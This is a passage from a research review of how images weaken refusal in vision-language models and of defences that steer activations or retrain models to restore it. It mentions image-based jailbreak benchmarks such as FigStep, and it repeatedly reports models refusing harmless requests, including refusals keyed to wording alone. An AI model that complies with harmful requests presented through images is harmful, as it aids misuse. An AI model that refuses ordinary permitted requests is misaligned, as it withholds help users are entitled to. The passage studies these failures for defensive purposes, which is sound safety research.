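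Those losses in ability were small for every defence, but some of the accuracy figures look wrong. In two tests of 15 combinations each, the image direction and the text direction have exactly the same accuracy every time. Their cosine is never above 0.65 and they restore different numbers of refusals, so their accuracies should not match in all 30 cases. One set of figures may be a copy of the other, so the loss in ability from at least one of these defences remains uncertain.

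### How large is the gain?

In the audit's best-known result, correcting the shift at layer 16 raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's refusal rate from 15.9 to 61.9 per cent. In the run that compared the defences, the same correction at the same layer reached only 34.9 per cent. Yin and colleagues attribute the lower figure to that run including the requests used to compute the direction, but including them should raise the refusal rate, if anything. A third test, with 40 requests, gave 32.5 per cent.

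In the third test, doubling the strength raised refusals from 32.5 to 72.5 per cent, and the rate was still rising at the highest strength tested. Comparing directions at equal strength is therefore not quite fair, because a direction that looks weak at one strength might do well at another. The paper also doesn't report what happens to harmless requests that sound risky, which the model would probably refuse at higher strengths.

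The measured gain depends most on how the researchers count refusals. It averaged 41 points when they searched for stock refusal phrases, but 8 when a judge model classified the answers. The phrase search counted 11 to 32 per cent of the uncorrected answers as refusals, while the judge counted 81 to 95 per cent, which by its count left few refusals to add. The two methods agreed on only 43 per cent of labels. The effect looks real, since the image direction still beat random directions in 13 of the 15 combinations. But most of the apparent gain may come from vague or evasive answers becoming ones that open with "I'm sorry".

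### Directions do not carry over between models

A correction would be easier to use if one vector worked for every model. Yin and colleagues tried exchanging vectors between LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B, whose image directions are nearly perpendicular. Without a correction, Pixtral refused 3 of 20 requests. With a correction at layer 20, it refused 15 using its own image direction and 2 using LLaVA's. Pixtral's direction did not help LLaVA, although LLaVA's own direction had little effect in that test either.

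This failure was almost certain because separate training gives each model its own arrangement of coordinates. For example, the thousandth number in a Pixtral activation has no particular relation to the thousandth number in a LLaVA activation. Two models could therefore respond to images in the same way and still have perpendicular directions. The result shows that vectors should not be copied from one model to another, but it doesn't show that the underlying mechanisms differ.

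The defence results also clarify the positive cosine between the image direction and the text direction within each model. The paper gives no formula for the text direction, so the cosine alone does not show whether images moved requests towards refusal or towards answering. Subtracting the text direction raised refusals in 13 of the 15 combinations and lowered them in none, so the text direction must point from refusal towards answering. The positive cosine therefore means that images moved these requests partly towards answering, as the shift account predicts.

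### When an image makes a model stricter

On borderline requests, which the audit left out, a blank image made some models stricter. For those models the same subtraction works in reverse.

Suppose images in the two-dimensional example raise the first coordinate by 1.5 instead of lowering it, and the model refuses any request whose first coordinate is above the midpoint of 2. An image then moves a harmless request from 0.8 to 2.3, and the model refuses it needlessly. Subtracting the image effect moves the request back to 0.8, and the model answers it, as it should. But an image also moves a mildly worded harmful request from 1.2 to 2.7, where the model refuses it. Subtracting the image effect returns that request to 1.2, and the model answers it.

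Experiments on real models show the same reversal. In the blank-image tests, subtracting the average shift made Qwen3-VL-8B refuse fewer harmless requests, but those tests could not show whether it would also refuse fewer borderline harmful ones. In MARS, re-centring made Molmo2 refuse fewer unsafe images as well as fewer safe ones.

CMRM is the most exposed to this problem because it subtracts the image effect from every input, whatever its direction. ShiftDC would also lower refusals wherever the caption version looks less harmful than the image version. JRS-Rem avoids the problem by acting only on shifts towards answering, and the steering step in MARS can only add refusals, so neither can correct needless refusals that an image causes.

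Anyone who applies such a correction therefore has to calibrate it for each model, first measuring how an image changes the model's refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, then computing the direction and choosing the layer on that model. Someone who tested only harmful requests would have chosen the same subtraction for LLaVA-1.5 Clean, which refuses less often when given an image, and would have missed the problem with Qwen3-VL-8B.

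## Can training bring images into line with text?

Run-time corrections must be applied to every input, whereas training makes one lasting change, either to the model's weights or to something fixed that accompanies every input. A trained model may refuse more harmful images because it now recognizes their harm, or because it has learned to refuse anything that resembles its training examples. More refusals are therefore better evidence of realignment when the training included no examples of refusal, since the model must then be using what it learned from text. Two of the methods, ReGap and TGA, train without refusal examples.

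### Pretraining with a penalty on distance

Training a projector to help the backbone predict captions does not force image vectors to lie near word embeddings. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one version of LLaVA-1.5 7B, image embeddings were more than 30 times as far from text embeddings as text embeddings were from each other.

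They measured this gap in several models by comparing the distributions of image and text vectors at every layer. Models with a larger gap gave more unsafe answers, with a correlation of 0.78 for the gap after pretraining and 0.71 after instruction tuning. But the appendix lists gap scores for only six models, including the one trained with their own method, and with six points a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The larger LLaVA models also had smaller gaps than the 7B ones, so size could explain part of the pattern.

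Their method, ReGap, adds a penalty $G$ to the caption loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}$. If an image has $m$ projected vectors $v_a$ and its caption has $n$ word embeddings $t_b$, then

$$G = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a,\,b}\lVert v_a - t_b\rVert^2, \qquad \text{total loss} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\, G.$$

The factor $\alpha$ scales the penalty down to the size of the caption loss. Yang and colleagues describe the penalty as fine-grained matching, but the algebra suggests something cruder. With $\bar v$ and $\bar t$ for the two averages, it equals

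$$G = \lVert \bar v - \bar t\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a}\lVert v_a - \bar v\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b}\lVert t_b - \bar t\rVert^2.$$

The last term is constant because this stage leaves the word embeddings unchanged. The penalty therefore pulls the average image vector towards the caption's average word embedding and moves the image vectors closer together. It doesn't match the word "gun" to the part of a photograph that shows a gun.

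The table groups the tests by where the harm lies and gives the average percentage of unsafe answers before and after ReGap.

| Model | All tests | Harm in the typed text | Harm in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 50.4 → 44.8 | 65.2 → 54.4 | 39.3 → 37.7 |
| ShareGPT4V | 39.5 → 30.6 | 47.0 → 33.4 | 33.9 → 28.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 54.4 → 30.1 | 54.4 → 30.1 | not tested |

ReGap helped most when the harm was in the typed words. LLaVA's unsafe rate on FigStep's typographic images fell only from 59.0 to 58.8 per cent. This suggests that ReGap makes images less likely to interfere with the refusal of harmful text, but there is little sign that it helps the backbone recognise harm in pictures. Even for typed harm, LLaVA's unsafe rate remained far above the 26.1 per cent of its text backbone.

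ReGap hardly reduced the model's ordinary ability. The paper reports an average fall from 49.6 to 48.5 across ten benchmarks, though the individual scores it lists average 47.1 and 46.5. It does not test for over-refusal, so ReGap may simply have made the model stricter whenever an image is present. Running the blank-image tests before and after ReGap would show whether the refusal threshold or the separation had changed.

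### Guiding images with captions

In 2024, after finding that images and their captions produce dissimilar activations, Xu and colleagues built a training method called text-guided alignment (TGA). It uses LLaVA's ordinary training images, about 1.2 million, and no image safety examples. For each image, a search model retrieves a related text from more than a million captions, and another model writes a caption for the image. The model being trained receives the retrieved text before the image.

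At each layer $j$, $\bar I_j$, $\bar C_j$ and $\bar R_j$ are the average activations for the image, its own caption and the retrieved text. Training adds this loss to the usual one for predicting the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} = \sum_j \Big[ -\cos(\bar I_j, \bar C_j) + \log\big(1 + e^{\cos(\bar R_j, \bar C_j) - \cos(\bar I_j, \bar C_j)}\big) \Big].$$

The first term moves the image closer to its caption. The second rewards the model for placing the image closer to that caption than the retrieved text is, so the model cannot do well just by copying the retrieved text.

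When asked to describe harmful images, the model trained with TGA avoided a toxic reply 9 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on the theme, compared with at most 2 per cent for LLaVA-1.6, which has the same backbone. The backbone itself avoided a toxic reply for 12 to 52 per cent of the captions, so the TGA model's rate on each theme was roughly half to three-quarters of the backbone's. The TGA model scored close to LLaVA-1.5 on ordinary visual tasks.

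Some of the gain may come from retrieved text, because the search database also contained 5,000 harmful texts. The search could match a picture of a gun to a harmful sentence, which the backbone would then read as typed words. In an ablation, TGA without retrieved text still did better than LLaVA-1.5, and giving retrieved text to LLaVA-1.5 barely helped. Training therefore accounts for at least part of the improvement.

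TGA provides better evidence of realignment than ReGap because refusals rose for harm shown only in the picture. Xu and colleagues also found that images and captions became more similar inside the model, but similarity between whole activations can rise without a change along the harm direction. A more direct test would compare activations along that direction for harmful pictures and closely matched harmless ones, before and after training.

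Later methods have mostly stopped matching an image's whole activation to a caption. ReGap works on the vectors that enter the backbone and needs no retrieval. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) acts earlier, in the encoder. The image and text of each pair in its training data are labelled separately as safe or unsafe, so training can redirect the unsafe half and preserve the safe one. Redirecting an unsafe image might prevent a harmful answer, but it might also remove information that the backbone needs to recognise the harm.

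### Moving harmful images past the refusal threshold

Zhang and colleagues start from a finished model and a narrower diagnosis, that harmful image requests fall short of an existing refusal threshold. Their method, MMALIGNER, trains the model to move these requests past it. It works at one layer, with the direction $\hat d$ from refused and harmless text and the threshold $\tau$ fitted on images. If $h_\theta(x)$ is the activation during training and $\mu$ is the average for harmless image inputs, the signed distance from the threshold is

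$$\delta(x) = \hat d \cdot \big(h_\theta(x) - \mu\big) - \tau.$$

A positive $\delta$ means that the input lies on the refusal side. Two losses act on harmful image inputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lower}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + e^{-\delta(x)})\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{upper}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0, \delta(x))^2\big].$$

The lower bound penalises inputs that fall short of the threshold. Its value is 2.13 at $\delta = -2$, 0.69 at the threshold and 0.13 at $\delta = 2$. The penalty falls smoothly and never quite reaches zero, although Zhang and colleagues call it a hard bound whose penalty vanishes at the threshold. The upper bound adds no penalty until an input crosses the threshold, then grows quickly, reaching 4 at $\delta = 2$. With equal weights, the sum of the two would be lowest at about $\delta = 0.22$, just inside the refusal region.

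The stability term keeps harmless image inputs where they were before training, at $h_0(x)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stable}} = \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \tilde\mu_B - \mu_B\rVert^2 + \lambda_3\lVert \tilde\sigma_B - \sigma_B\rVert^2\big].$$

The second part also preserves the mean $\mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_B$ of each batch of harmless inputs. Training alternates between harmful and harmless batches and updates a small set of added weights.

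After training on 200 pairs, the four open models refused an average of 99.81 per cent of 772 held-out harmful requests. Fine-tuning on refusals with the same amount of data reached 67.26 per cent. Scores on the general benchmarks MMBench and MMStar fell by about 1.1 and 1.6 per cent. Without the lower bound, most of the gain disappeared.

The benefit of the upper bound is less clear. Removing it lowered the average MMBench score from 70.7 to 68.4, but halving its weight lowered the score more, to 63.8, which is hard to explain.

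The 99 per cent figure also depends on what counts as a refusal. The judge counted answers that only described the image as refusals, and the printed answers from LLaVA-NeXT after training are all descriptions. When asked for steps to install hidden cameras, the model described a security camera on a wall. That answer is safe, but it doesn't show that the model recognised the harm.

Over-refusal looks low, with at most 3.33 per cent of harmless requests refused. However, the rates differ by multiples of 1.67 points, which suggests that the test used only about 60 requests, and the printed examples concern vaccination and economic growth. On SaLAD, a collection of everyday safety scenarios not used in training, the average refusal rate rose from 23.75 to 75 per cent. Each model's rate is a multiple of 5, so each may have received as few as 20 requests.

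MMALIGNER trains the same quantity that Zhang and colleagues used to diagnose the failure, and its direction mixes harm with refusal. If harmful inputs cross the threshold after training, that would therefore show only that the training worked as intended. The model may also have learned from clues in the typed line. In the printed examples, harmful requests mention "an activity" and harmless ones mention "a development goal" or a healthcare intervention. The gains on other benchmarks make it unlikely that the model learned only this wording. Researchers could test recognition directly by asking the trained model whether each request could cause harm, as Zhao and colleagues did with text, because answering yes to that question is not a refusal.

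### Training the input and freezing the model

Li and colleagues leave the model's weights alone and train a fixed addition to its input, which they call a security tensor. The visual version adds the same pattern to every image. The textual version inserts 100 to 300 learned vectors between the image and the typed words. With $f$ for the model's output and $\delta$ now for the tensor, training minimises

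$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(f(x,t,\delta),\, y_{\text{refuse}})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f(x,t,\delta)\,\Vert\, f(x,t))\big].$$

The first term teaches refusal of harmful images $x$ with harmless text $t$. The second keeps answers to harmless requests close to the originals.

The training set had 1,000 examples: 400 harmful images with neutral questions, 200 ordinary requests and 400 contrast examples. Each contrast example pairs a harmless image with a question worded much like one asked about a harmful image, so that the tensor cannot rely on wording alone. For instance, one harmful example asks how to make someone look like the injured body in the picture, and the matching contrast example asks how to train someone to fly the aeroplane in the picture.

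Llama-3.2-11B-Vision's refusal rate on harmful images rose from 24.84 per cent to 84.23 per cent with the visual tensor and to 81.89 per cent with the textual one. The training images showed blood, pornography, guns and insulting gestures, but refusals rose about as much in other categories, such as privacy and racial harm. LLaVA-1.5 reached only about 50 per cent, which Li and colleagues attribute to its weaker text safety. This would be expected if the tensors draw on a model's existing tendency to refuse.

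They also ran the most informative test of any of these methods, giving the models new, harmless pictures of flowers and fruit with questions worded like the harmful ones.

| Tensor in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | Ordinary requests refused (%) | Flowers and fruit, similar wording, refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 7.75 | 35 |
| Textual | 0.50 | 38 |

Wording alone evidently causes many refusals, but the models refused harmful pictures much more often, so the picture matters too. Tensors trained without the contrast examples made the models refuse more than 90 per cent of those examples, although their pictures were harmless.

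The contrast examples seem to come from CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, so a tensor could partly separate them from the harmful photographs by sharpness. This may help explain the high refusal rate for flowers and fruit. Harmless photographs of similar quality to the harmful ones would make a better contrast.

A different team, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DAVSP*, shrink each image slightly and surround it with a trained border 30 pixels wide. This leaves the picture itself free of added patterns. They first compute a direction from 470 harmful requests that the model reliably refuses and 470 harmless ones. If $s(x)$ is an input's position along it, and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average positions of the two groups, the main loss is

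$$\max(0,\ \mu_+ - s(x)) \ \text{ for harmful inputs,} \qquad \max(0,\ s(x) - \mu_-) \ \text{ for harmless ones.}$$

An input that is already beyond its group's average adds nothing. A smaller term trains the wording of the answer.

On FigStep, which was not in the training data, LLaVA-1.5-13B resisted 84.2 per cent of harmful requests with DAVSP, compared with 43.0 per cent with no defence. DAVSP always combines the border with a written safety prompt. In LLaVA the prompt alone reached only 44.2 per cent, so nearly all of the gain came from the border. In Qwen2-VL, however, the prompt alone reached 96.8 per cent and the border added just 2.4 points. LLaVA's MME score fell from 1,818 to 1,602 with both and to 1,538 with the prompt alone, so the prompt probably caused the drop.

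DAVSP gives weaker evidence of realigned recognition than the security tensors do. The 600 harmful training examples came from MM-SafetyBench and the 100 harmless ones from MM-Vet, a test of general ability, so the border could learn to respond to the style of the question. DAVSP's direction also comes from requests the model had refused. Repeating the flowers-and-fruit test with the border would show how much its effect depends on the picture.

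### How does ordinary safety fine-tuning compare?

The simplest alternative is to train the model on harmful image requests paired with refusals. This can greatly increase refusals, but the model may learn to refuse for the wrong reasons. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that some ways of opening a question in the VLGuard training set occurred mostly in harmful examples and others mostly in harmless ones. Models trained on the set refused largely according to this wording, so they also refused harmless questions. Training a model to unlearn harmful answers, without giving it refusals to imitate, cut needless refusals by more than 84 per cent.

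Rong and colleagues (2026) found that training Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on VLGuard raised its refusal rate from 21 to 95 per cent on MOSSBench, a collection of harmless image requests that models often refuse. One of Zhang and colleagues' comparison methods refused nearly every harmful request but also many harmless ones. Their appendix describes training that paired safe requests with refusals too, which may explain why.

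A better mixture of examples avoids much of this. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) combined 120 to 300 refusals with about 3,000 or more harmless examples. The model itself generated the harmless answers, which helped preserve its normal behaviour. Each method's results in the table come from its own tests, so the rates cannot be used to rank the methods.

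| Method | Harmful training examples | Harmless requests refused afterwards | Harm outside the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReGap | None | Not measured | FigStep, unsafe answers: 59.0 → 58.8% (LLaVA-1.5 7B) |
| TGA | No image safety data | Not measured | Harmful images avoided: at most 2% in LLaVA-1.6, 9–31% with TGA |
| MMALIGNER | 200 pairs | 0–3.3% | SaLAD refusals: 23.75 → 75% |
| Security tensors, Llama-3.2 | 400 | 0.5–7.75%, or 35–38% with similar wording | New categories: 25–35% → 70–93% |
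| DAVSP, LLaVA-1.5-13B | 600, plus 470 for the direction | Not measured | FigStep: 43.0 → 84.2%, with a safety prompt |
| Fine-tuning by Shayegani and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B | 120–300 | MOSSBench: 15.3 → 24.7% | Robot safety: 45.7 → 79.9% |

Methods that act on activations are therefore not the only ones that transfer to new kinds of harm or work with a small training set. Only Shayegani and colleagues report results on harmless requests chosen because models tend to refuse them, so the low rates for MMALIGNER may partly reflect an easier test.

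They also found that, after fine-tuning, the models' internal representations of harmful requests had moved towards a refusal direction computed from text, while those of harmless requests stayed near the harmless end. MMALIGNER trains for this pattern explicitly, but here it appeared after training on example answers. Successful refusal training apparently produces this pattern at the last input position, regardless of what the model has learned about harm.

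A further experiment, by Shayegani and colleagues, separates recognition from refusal more clearly. It posed each harmful question in two forms, one requesting a written answer and the other a box drawn around part of the image. After safety training on examples that asked only for written answers, Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals on one benchmark rose from 78.0 to 86.5 per cent for written answers but fell from 9.7 to 1.8 per cent for boxes. Better recognition of harm should have increased both. The training set also contained many ordinary box-drawing examples and only 20 refusals, which may have taught the model to comply whenever asked for a box. VisionReasoner-7B, which writes out its reasoning, shows the gap between recognition and refusal more directly. Before any safety training, its reasoning supported refusal on 64.5 per cent of requests that relied on stereotypes, but it drew a box for more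 than 99 per cent of them.

### What if the harm never registered?

A threshold learned from text can help only if something marks the image request as harmful. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this limit applies to harm the backbone never learned to refuse.

The objection also applies to harm that the backbone would refuse if it were described in text. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) studies typed requests that are dangerous only because of the accompanying image. It finds that explicitly harmful text is crucial for activating a model's awareness of danger, and proposes transferring the signal from such text to the image cases. But a method that adds this signal still has to identify which images need it.

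Results from the frozen models partly answer the objection. A security tensor is the same for every input, so it carries no information about whether a photograph shows a wound or a flower. If the model's refusals differ between the two pictures when the wording is the same, the model must already distinguish them. Li and colleagues' results suggest that it does for some obvious kinds of harm, although remaining differences in wording and image quality make it hard to say to what extent.

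It is much less likely to be enough for the laundry detergent pod on a child's saucer. In Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues' tests, models often identified such objects but barely detected the danger of combining them. MMALIGNER and ordinary fine-tuning could in principle teach this, because they change the model's weights. But the model would be learning a new kind of harm, and 200 requests whose harm can be stated in words are unlikely to cover it. The training set would need dangerous combinations paired with nearly identical safe ones, so that only the hazard separates the requests to refuse from those to answer.
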